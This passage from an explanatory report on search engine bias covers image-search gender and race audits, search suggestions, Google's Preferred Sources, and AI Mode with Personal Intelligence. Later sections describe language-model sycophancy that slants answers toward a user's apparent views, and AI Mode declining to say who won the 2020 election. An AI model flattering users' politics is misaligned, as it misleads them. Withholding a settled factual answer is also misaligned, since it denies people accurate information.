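There is far more evidence on how results portray groups, most of it about pictures of people at work. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and paid people to label the gender of everyone pictured. They dropped occupations with too many unclear pictures, which left 45 to compare with US labour statistics.

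The images were close to reality but slightly underrepresented women. In an occupation where half the workers are women, about 45% of the images would show women (margin of error 39% to 48%). Kay and colleagues also report that images exaggerate stereotypes, making a mostly male job look even more male, but the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.06). If both tendencies are real, together they reduce the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs, and they roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones.

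A search engine's image results could exactly match the gender balance of an occupation and still make one gender look out of place. Many pictures of female construction workers, for example, showed women in sexualised costumes rather than actual building workers. Across occupations, raters judged pictures that went against the gender stereotype to be slightly less professional and less appropriate.

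Pew Research Center (2018) studied image search results for 105 occupations, using software to identify the gender of the people shown. According to Valley News, the images made the job look more male than it is for 57% of the occupations, including bartending and medical science, where women outnumber men. Women also tended to appear lower on the page than men (Pew Research Center, *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*).

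But Pew's results contradict the idea that images exaggerate stereotypes. In 38% of the jobs, at least 80% of workers were of one gender, while only 21% of the image searches were that lopsided, according to HR Dive. Software errors could explain part of this difference. If 85% of the people in a set of pictures are men and the software misclassifies one in ten people of each gender, it will report 78% men (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1), which is below the 80% threshold. Such errors make image results look more mixed than they are.

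Google's image results had not clearly improved by 2020. In *An Image of Society* (2021), Metaxa and colleagues estimated that for an occupation that is half women, 42% of the people in the images were women. They call this little improvement on the 2013 figure of 45%, but it isn't clear evidence of a decline either, because 42% is within the earlier margin of error. For an occupation where 22% of workers are people of colour, the same as in the US workforce as a whole, only 16% of the people in the images were people of colour, which is a proportionally larger shortfall than the one for women.

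### Pictures compared with text, and countries with each other

Images may skew the portrayal of gender more than text does. A photograph of a surgeon nearly always shows the surgeon's gender, which an article can leave out. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found stronger gender associations in online images than in online text. Women also appeared less often in the images than in text or in US census figures. In an experiment, people who looked up occupations through image search had more gender-biased beliefs afterward than people who looked up written descriptions.

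Labour statistics can't serve as a baseline for a search that names no job. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), used the query "person", for which the obvious baseline is the population. They searched Google in 37 countries in each country's main language and compared the number of men and women in the first 100 images. Men made up a larger share of the images in countries with more gender inequality.

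This could mean that search engines pick up inequality from the websites they index. A comparison of countries can't establish that, because more unequal countries also differ in wealth, language and how much local material is online, and any of these could affect the pictures.

Parliaments allow a stricter test because their real gender mix is public. In *Finding the white male*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024) searched for pictures of 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. Women made up about 29% of the people shown, slightly above their 26.7% share of the world's parliamentary seats. Google significantly underrepresented women in 20 chambers and overrepresented them in 21, with no significant difference in the other 43. Those 43 included the US House of Representatives. For the US Senate, women's share of the pictures was 5.8 percentage points below their share of seats.

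Google's pictures of parliaments were therefore roughly accurate on average. Rohrbach and colleagues still describe women as underrepresented because they compare women with men, not with the number of women elected. They also say in their abstract that the image searches underrepresent non-white politicians, but the image audits measured only gender.

### Whether the pictures change beliefs

Kay and colleagues asked people what share of the workers in various jobs are women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image results with an altered gender mix and asked again. In percentages, their model of the second answer is:

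second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the images

Later papers often report this as a shift of about 7%, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. A page showing only women would raise the estimate by 7 points compared with a page showing only men. The skew that Kay and colleagues found, 45% women instead of 50%, would lower it by about a third of a point. They suggest the effect could build up as people see such pages for years, but they did not test this.

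Rohrbach and colleagues showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a page of pictures of their own lower house, with either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men. This 40-point difference in women's share moved estimates of the real share by 11 to 12 points, or about 0.28 points for each point of difference, four times the effect in the earlier study. These participants answered the same question before and after seeing the page, which could have revealed the study's purpose. The effect on estimates of women's share was about as large (11.5 points) in a second experiment, where 781 people answered only once and so were less likely to guess the purpose. That experiment also tested race, and a page with too few non-white politicians lowered estimates of their share by 7.5 points.

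Prior knowledge may explain some of the difference between the studies. In Kay and colleagues' data, people's first estimates for ordinary jobs were quite accurate, so pictures could add little. Vlasceanu and Amodio instead showed people mock image results for professions they had probably never heard of. According to the Institute for Public Relations, those who saw more balanced results thought women more likely to do the job and chose to hire more of them in a hypothetical task. Like Epstein and Robertson's experiments with Australian candidates, this shows how search results can influence people who have almost no other information.

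Rohrbach and colleagues used pages with 50% or 10% women, both far from the roughly 29% that Google showed for parliaments on average. The share of women in real pictures of the House of Representatives matched its membership, so those pictures should not mislead anyone about it. For the Senate, a 5.8-point shortfall of women would lower estimates by about 1.6 points (5.8 × 0.28).

### What people search for

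Occupation queries may not represent image search as a whole, since researchers chose them rather than searchers. Gleason and colleagues started with the 54,070 different image queries that their participants had typed. Fewer than 5% were open-ended searches for people, such as "tuxedo" or "stretching", rather than searches for objects or a particular person. Over 30% of these open-ended searches were about fashion.

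The researchers ran the queries on Google and Bing in August 2022 and had workers label the people in the top 15 images for 220 of the queries. Women appeared slightly more often than men, but the difference could be chance. The lack of a clear overall skew doesn't contradict the findings on occupations, because a surplus of women in fashion could offset a shortage elsewhere.

Between 81% and 87% of the people pictured looked 40 or younger, while the US median age is about 39. Searches about children partly explain this, but people also looked younger than the median in searches about fashion, sport and medicine.

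Most of the people pictured also had light skin, with about two-thirds scoring 3 or less on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10. Gleason and colleagues compared the average score with the scale's midpoint, 5.5, because nobody had measured the population's skin tone on that scale. The midpoint is a weak baseline for a country where 59% of people are white and not Hispanic, since a representative set of pictures would probably also average below 5.5. The audit therefore doesn't show how far the pictures differ from the population.

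Google introduced the scale in 2022 to label images and test its systems for fairness, because older scales represented darker skin poorly. Gleason and colleagues collected their images the same year, too early to judge whether the scale had any effect on search.

A change at the job site LinkedIn is better documented. Bandy reports that LinkedIn tested a new ranking for recruiters that gave a representative gender mix in 95% of searches, up from 50%, and then introduced it worldwide. LinkedIn had an easier task than Google because it knows who its candidates are and can compare a list of results with everyone who matches the search.

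### Names, arrests and "black girls"

The best-known findings on race come from *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, a 2013 study by the American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney of the advertisements that appear when someone searches for a person's name. Sweeney searched for 2,184 names. According to Bandy's review, advertisements suggesting that the person had been arrested tended to appear with names associated with Black people, while names associated with white people tended to bring up neutral advertisements or none.

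Whatever their own race, employers who looked up a Black applicant were more likely to see the word "arrest" beside the name, whether or not the applicant had a record. The pattern alone doesn't show who was responsible. An advertiser could have chosen different wording for different names, or Google's system could have learned that people clicked more on the arrest wording for some names than for others. In the second case, Google's system would be spreading the public's prejudice.

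In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the American information scholar Safiya Noble argues that search engines are advertising businesses, though people treat them like libraries, and that the results for a group's name can reflect whoever profits most from that name. Her central example is a Google search for "black girls". Half of the top ten results were sexualised or pornographic, and only three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls.

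One query can't show how common such results are, but Noble's argument doesn't depend on their being common, because a page like that can do harm even if most other pages are fine. Later audits based on averages are therefore a poor test of her argument. Gleason and colleagues, for instance, removed 15% of the open-ended queries about people because they returned sexual images, and the team wanted to avoid exposing workers to them. As a result, their audit could not have found the problem Noble described.

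Overrepresentation can be harmful too. Gleason and colleagues summarise an audit of six search engines that found non-white people overrepresented in pictures of migrants. Showing more people from a minority on a results page helps only if they aren't shown in a stereotyped way.

### Search suggestions about politicians

Search suggestions can associate a person with a topic before the user sees any results. In 2012, Bettina Wulff, the wife of Germany's former president, sued Google because typing her name brought up suggestions such as "escort". Press coverage led more people to search for and click on those suggestions, which strengthened the association. Google and its competitors now filter out harmful suggestions, but a filter that checks phrases one at a time can't detect a pattern across many people, such as "husband" being suggested for female politicians more often than "wife" is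 for male politicians.

Earlier audits of German politicians found fewer political suggestions for women than for men. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, found instead that a larger share of women's suggestions were political. They entered the names of 55 politicians into Google, alone and followed by each letter of the alphabet, then entered each suggestion as a new query, and so on for eight levels. After cleaning, this produced 7,919 different suggestions, which an algorithm sorted into political terms, places and personal matters. Places made up a smaller share of the suggestions for women than for men, while the share of personal suggestions was about the same for both.

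Haak and Schaer think the results changed because they looked beyond the first ten suggestions. If so, the earlier audits may still better describe what most people see, since few searchers follow suggestions eight levels down.

The reversal may also have nothing to do with how Google treats women. The three shares add up to 100%, so if women get a smaller share of place suggestions, at least one of their other shares must rise. Some of the place suggestions, such as "architect bochum", seem to refer to namesakes. If the men on the list had more namesakes, the women's suggestions would look more political. The gender comparison also did not account for office, although current ministers got more political suggestions than other politicians. Given these problems and a result that only just reached significance (p = 0.045), the reversal is weak grounds for overturning the earlier findings.

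### What the pictures should match

All these audits need a baseline, and choosing one is as contentious for gender and race as it is for politics. Kay and colleagues write that a search engine could accept exaggerated stereotypes, match the workforce, or show men and women equally.

In July 2013, women made up 11% of the people in Google's top 100 images for "CEO", compared with 27% of American chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). The table shows the estimated effect of a different mix of women and men in the images on the share of chief executives that viewers believe are women. It uses two findings: for each additional percentage point of women in the images, viewers' estimates rose by 0.07 points in Kay and colleagues' study and 0.28 points in Rohrbach and colleagues' study.

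| Women in the pictures | What this matches | Rise in estimates, smaller effect | Rise in estimates, larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Google's page in 2013 | None | None |
| 27% | American chief executives | 1 point | 4 points |
| 50% | The population | 3 points | 11 points |

Raising the share of women from 11% to 27% makes the page both more accurate and more equal, so people who disagree about the ideal should agree on that change. Beyond 27%, making the page more equal makes it less accurate. A page that is half women might encourage more women to aim for the job. In Metaxa and colleagues' experiments, the mix of people in the pictures affected viewers' sense of whether they would belong in an occupation. But such a page could also give viewers the impression that women have already reached equality in boardrooms, which would weaken the case for addressing the inequality that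 remains.

Even the 27% figure for women is open to dispute. It covers chief executives in general, but the heads of the largest companies, who are photographed most, were much more likely to be men. If women also made up 11% of the CEO pictures on the web, Google's ranking added nothing to the skew. Kay and colleagues did not establish whether the ranking or the supply of pictures caused the skew.

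Search companies also have a commercial reason not to correct stereotypes. Kay and colleagues found that people asked to choose the best picture for a presentation tended to pick one that matched the job's majority gender. People also rated pages of results for male-dominated jobs more highly when they showed more men. A search engine that learns from clicks would therefore tend to return to stereotyped results, even if it started with an accurate mix.

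The best baseline probably depends on the query. For a parliament, accuracy matters most, because voters may use the pictures to judge how well it represents them. A page that showed the House of Representatives as half women would hide that 71% of its members are men. The general population is a better standard for "fall outfits", because anyone might wear the clothes and nobody learns a statistic from the pictures. Occupations are harder, because a journalist illustrating an article on who runs American companies and a teacher making a careers poster may both type "CEO" but need different mixes of pictures.

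## News sources chosen by users and answers written by AI

Nearly all the academic audits described so far tested ranked links that Google selected. Google has since added two features. People can name the news outlets they want to see more often, and a language model can answer a question with prose and a few supporting links instead of a ranked list. Either feature could make what liberals and conservatives read differ more than the ranking of links did.

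### Choosing outlets in advance

Google launched Preferred Sources in the United States and India on August 12, 2025. *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* (Osborn, 2025) explains that a searcher clicks an icon beside Top Stories and picks any number of outlets. When those outlets have published something fresh and relevant to the search, their articles appear more often in Top Stories, or in a separate block labelled "From your sources". Over half of the people who tried an early version picked four or more outlets.

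The feature spread quickly, as Google's announcements and trade coverage show.

| Date | Change | Different sites chosen so far |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Launch in the US and India | Not given |
| Late 2025 | English-language searches worldwide | Not given |
| April 2026 | All supported languages | Over 200,000 |
| May 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Over 345,000 |
| August 2026 | A button that publishers can put on their own pages | Over 600,000 |
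| December 2026 | Merger with follows in Discover, Google's news feed, under the name Favorites | Not given |

Google has merged users' preferred sources across Search and Discover, so a publisher someone already follows in Discover now counts as a favourite in search too. Google says use of Preferred Sources grew more than sevenfold in 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*).

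These figures don't measure how many people use the feature. Google counts sites, and one million people or a hundred million could have chosen those 600,000 sites. The sevenfold increase is also hard to interpret without the starting number.

The feature's effect on segregation depends heavily on how many people use it. Suppose it moves the news its users see by 0.10 on the audience scale, to the right for strong Republicans and to the left for strong Democrats. The gap between the two groups would widen by 0.20 among users. If 2% of people used the feature, the average gap would widen by only 0.004. If 30% did, it would widen by 0.06, more than the whole exposure gap that Robertson and colleagues measured in 2020 (0.037).

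Google also reports in *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026) that people are twice as likely to click through to a site after marking it as preferred. That could happen without any change in what they like. If someone clicks on 5% of the articles they see from a newspaper, and Google shows them twice as many, they will click twice as often. People may also mark a site just when they are becoming more interested in it.

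### Selective exposure built into the engine

Preferred Sources is closer to selective exposure than to a filter bubble. Someone who adds Fox News to their favourites knows what kind of filter they are choosing, like the Fox News viewers in Pariser's contrast. Google also marks the resulting links with a badge.

Unlike with a television channel, a person chooses a news source once, and Google applies that choice to later searches on subjects the person may not have had in mind. People can choose only a whole domain or subdomain, such as example.com, not a section such as example.com/blog. A reader who picks a newspaper for its football coverage could therefore see more of its political coverage as well. People who followed a publisher in Discover before the merger did not choose to change their search results.

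The feature also tends to strengthen existing habits, because publishers use their own pages to ask readers to select them, and regular readers are the most likely to see the request. Southern (2026) argues in *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles* that it rewards publishers that readers already trust, at the expense of sites that are not yet well known. This concern is about competition between publishers and would apply equally if everyone's favourites were politically moderate.

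Google's main reassurance is that people will "still see content from other sites". The effect is also limited because Google raises only fresh and relevant articles from a favourite, so it can't raise an outlet that has published nothing on the subject. However, neither point guarantees other outlets a minimum number of places. A searcher would still see content from another site even if a favourite took four of five places in Top Stories.

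It is also unclear whether people choose sources along political lines. Google's examples are a sports blog and a local news outlet, and someone who picks four outlets may pick ones with different political leanings. A conservative who adds both the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times could end up with a more balanced page than before.

An auditor could test the feature more easily than most kinds of personalisation, because users state their preferences explicitly. One account could choose Fox News, another the New York Times, and two more nothing. If all four ran the same search at the same moment, any difference between the last two would show how much results vary by chance, and comparing the first two with them would show how many places a chosen source gains. This would measure how strongly Google responds to a choice, but finding out which sources people choose would require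 volunteers to share their lists.

### How AI Mode writes an answer

Google shows AI-written answers in two places. AI Overviews are summaries that appear on the ordinary results page. AI Mode, which Google introduced as an experiment in March 2025, is a separate tab where people can also ask follow-up questions.

*Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) uses Google's documentation to describe how AI Mode answers a question. The model turns the question into a set of related searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" leads to searches about herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, has said that one request can set off tens, hundreds or thousands of these searches. Google's ranking systems retrieve pages for them, and the model writes a single reply from those pages and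 attaches links.

When an AI turns one query into several searches, the query's wording can matter less or more. "Nuclear energy is good" could lead to searches about costs, accidents and waste, and so to a more balanced answer than a search for those words alone. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing do something like this. But "dangers of nuclear energy" could just as easily lead to twenty searches, each about a different danger, and the answer would then look thorough while covering only one side.

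Answers can also be tailored to the user at more points than before. Two people who type the same question could get different related searches, different pages for the same searches, or different prose from the same pages. An auditor who sees only the final reply can't tell which of these happened.

Favourite sources also affect AI answers, but how much is uncertain. When Google extended the feature to AI answers in May 2026, *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* mainly described labels that would make links from chosen outlets easier to spot. Google's current documentation goes further, saying that content from a favourite is "more likely to appear as a supporting link".

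It does not say whether the text of the answer also changes. Press Gazette describes the feature as letting people curate the sources that Google draws on to generate its AI answers. If that is right, a reader whose favourites are all conservative might get a more conservative account of events as well as conservative links. If Google instead writes the answer first and then picks links to support it, the text would stay the same. Comparing the answers given to accounts with opposite favourites would help show which is the case.

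### Email, photos and spending

In January 2026, Google began to let AI Mode use people's private data through a feature called Personal Intelligence. At first the feature covered Gmail and Google Photos and was available only to paying subscribers in the United States who searched in English. In *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, Google gives the example of a family planning a holiday. AI Mode can find the hotel booking in their email and suggest an ice cream parlour because their photos include many ice cream selfies.

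Google added more sources on November 23. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reports that people could now connect Google Wallet, which contains information about their spending, and that Google Drive and the Gemini chatbot would follow within weeks. Calendar had already joined Gmail and Photos as a source. The report says the new connections are open to users who opt in and does not mention a paid subscription.

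Connecting an app is therefore voluntary, but another change Google announced the same day seems to be on by default. AI Overviews and AI Mode will give more weight to a person's recent searches, and people can turn this off in their settings. *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) also describes this change separately from the app connections. Tailoring that is on by default is likely to reach many more people than tailoring they have to turn on.

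Google's examples of Personal Intelligence concern travel, shopping, money and tax, not news or politics. None of the published studies discussed here tests its effect on political answers, though there are reasons to do so.

An inbox can contain campaign newsletters, receipts for political donations and subscriptions to partisan magazines, which are far more direct evidence of someone's politics than the clicks that Pariser worried about. Google says it does not design its ranking systems to infer political affiliation, but this offers limited reassurance if a model can read a donation receipt, which already makes the affiliation fairly clear.

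Such information could also create a filter bubble without anyone at Google intending it, because language models tend to align their answers with what appear to be the user's views. Damião and colleagues cite research on this tendency, called sycophancy. If AI Mode retrieved a conservative's email while answering a question about immigration, a sycophantic model could adjust the emphasis of its answer. Whether this happens depends on which data Google retrieves for political questions. It may retrieve none, since unlike a question about a coat, which gives the system a reason to look for a flight to Chicago, a question about immigration policy gives it no obvious reason to open the user's email.

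Google acknowledges that Personal Intelligence can draw false connections between unrelated topics. It plans to add a "Personalization" icon below tailored answers to show what context AI Mode used. People will be able to correct that context, for example by writing that they are no longer vegetarian. That should make the tailoring more visible than it was in 2009. But people are unlikely to correct a slant towards their own views, because they are unlikely to notice it as an error.

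### What happens to the old measures

The measures auditors developed for ranked links work badly on AI answers, mainly because so much of the content is in the text. An auditor can still calculate the Jaccard index for the links two answers cite. But two replies about a tax cut could cite the same five articles, giving an index of 1, and still leave readers with quite different impressions because one opens with growth and the other with the deficit. Presch's coffee searches showed the same problem on a small scale, since the two opposing snippets came from the same Mayo Clinic article.

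Audience scores have a similar weakness. An AI answer can take an unemployment figure from a partisan site or a Trump quotation from CNN, and the outlet's score describes neither the figure nor the quotation. Even with ranked links, the source was only a rough guide to what a person reads, and it is a rougher one when a model paraphrases and combines several sources.

Auditors can score the text itself, but each method has problems. Counting party phrases relies on loaded vocabulary, so it can miss a partisan argument that a model has summarised in neutral words. Paid readers can recognise emphasis but are slow. Using another language model is faster, but in Damião and colleagues' audit of searches about Israel and Palestine, GPT-4o rated far more articles as neutral than human readers did.

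What an AI answer emphasises matters more if people read it without clicking through to its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Some of the difference in clicks on ordinary results may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary, but the links cited in summaries seem to do little to expose people to other outlets.

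Pew also found that the summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often, and that the same three sites came up most often in ordinary results. None of the three can be placed meaningfully on a left-right scale. Reddit threads can contain any political view, but an audience score would be the same for all of them. An audit of political skew in citations would have to examine the individual threads, videos and articles.

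Noise is also a larger problem, because a model can word its reply differently each time. Suppose AI Mode mentions immigration in 60% of its replies to a Republican who asks about the main issues in an election, and in 50% of its replies to a Democrat. An auditor who collected one reply for each person would have a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) of finding immigration in the Democrat's reply but not the Republican's. To detect the difference reliably, the auditor would need nearly 400 replies for each person, far more than the one duplicate account used in the 2012 experiments could provide.

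Google can change the model while auditors are collecting 400 replies. According to Rijo, AI Mode started on a version of Gemini 2.0 and moved to Gemini 2.5, then to Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Google can announce a change through an executive's social media post, and by August observers disagreed about which model most people were getting. Auditors who collected replies across such a change could mistake its effects for those of the news or the user.

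The most personal tailoring also happens behind a login, where synthetic users are least realistic. A new account has no email, photographs or spending for Google to use. A researcher could fill its inbox with invented party newsletters, but this would be a cruder version of the partisan browsing histories created for earlier audits. Real volunteers would work better. Each could ask the same political question many times with their apps connected and many times without, which would hold the person, place and device constant. Recruitment would be difficult because volunteers would have to let researchers see answers that might contain private details.

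Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes reports that show owners which of their pages appear in AI answers, how often, and in which countries. Auditors lack this data, which Google is giving first to some owners in the UK. If enough left-leaning and right-leaning publishers pooled their reports, researchers could estimate whether Google's citations lean one way overall. The reports as described would not help test the filter bubble claim, because they give the country where a page appeared but not the politics of the people who saw it.

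### Asking questions in a conversation

A chatbot could also narrow what people see by changing how they search. Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), before AI Mode existed. In their first experiment, people who looked into a topic with a conversational system built on a language model asked more one-sided questions than people who used conventional search. In the second, the researchers had the model express an opinion, and users' questions were even more one-sided when that opinion matched their own.

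Both effects start with the user's own questions, so they are a form of selective exposure. But the second experiment also shows how a system can reinforce it. If each reply supports the user's view and leads to a narrower question, the next reply is less likely to include other views. With ranked links, a person who asks a one-sided question sees several headlines at once, and one of them may present a different view.

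Sharma and colleagues deliberately gave their model an opinion, so their second experiment does not show that AI Mode would have this effect. Leung and Urminsky's observation about Bing also shows that a company can design an AI system to broaden a loaded question. Any such effect would depend on whether a given product's answers agree with its users' views in practice, and that can change whenever the company replaces the model.

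### Who won in 2020

In late October 2026, a week before the US midterm elections, Google's AI Mode stopped telling Americans who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) describes screenshots that people posted on October 28. AI Mode told them that Donald Trump had won in 2016 and 2024, but when they asked about 2020, it referred them to the Federal Election Commission's official results. The writer Charles C. Mann got both kinds of response about a minute apart, from queries that differed by one digit.

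In *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) asked AI Mode whether Joe Biden had won in 2020 and whether Donald Trump had, and it answered neither question. Google's Gemini app did name Biden as the winner, Katz (2026) reported in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*.

Location made a clear difference. Molloy describes tests by two other outlets that used VPNs, services that make a connection appear to come from another country. Ars Technica got direct answers through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. Sarah Fielding of Fast Company, who was in Britain, got Biden's name until she switched her VPN to the United States, and then AI Mode would not name a winner. Her test resembles a small audit because the person and the question stayed the same while the apparent location changed. Neither outlet measured noise, but chance is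 unlikely to explain the difference when so many people in the United States got the same refusal.

The refusals were a case of localisation rather than a filter bubble. None of the coverage linked them to a person's politics or search history, and a Democrat in the United States could get one as easily as a Republican. They are better evidence of a possible skew in what everyone in one country sees. Trump has always denied losing in 2020, so singling out that result as one to look up fits his position better than Biden's, even though the reply itself favoured neither.

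Most of the measures in use would have missed this skew. AI Mode's reply named no party, so a count of mentions would not have detected it. The reply also contained no partisan phrases, and the one source it recommended was a government agency. Damião and colleagues excluded queries that led to refusals before scoring their 205 chatbot answers. That is sensible if refusals are spread evenly, but it would have removed the evidence in this case, because AI Mode's skew was in what it refused to answer. An auditor could have found the skew only by comparing how AI Mode treated similar elections.

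Google said it was fixing the problem, which it blamed on a "technical gap". It said its systems check replies about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and replies about older ones against historical records, but that there was a gap for the 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races. AI Mode named Biden again when Molloy tried it at 6:35 p.m. Eastern Time on October 28, and Newsweek confirmed the change the next morning.

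The explanation is plausible. A contest that is too old for one set of records and too new for the other would fail the check, and a cautious system might then refer people to an official source. This also fits an early screenshot in which Google's AI gave no answer on whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election. Deliberate favouritism towards Trump would not obviously have affected answers about Senate races.

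Google's explanation does not say why people abroad got answers. Google may run the check only on searches from the United States, which would explain the whole pattern, but it has not said so. Molloy, who sent questions and got no reply, thinks the check probably failed, but stresses that nobody outside Google can tell whether this was a glitch or a decision. Many commentators suspected a decision, partly because Google had recently adopted Trump's new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario on its maps for American users.

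Outsiders could establish what AI Mode replied and roughly where, but not when the refusals began, how many people received one, whether the gap existed before October, or what Google changed to end it. Screenshots don't show any of this, and the refusals stopped before anyone could have organised a proper audit. Only Google's internal records could settle these questions. The European rules that give researchers a way to get such records would probably not help, because they cover risks to the EU and the refusals affected searches from the United States.
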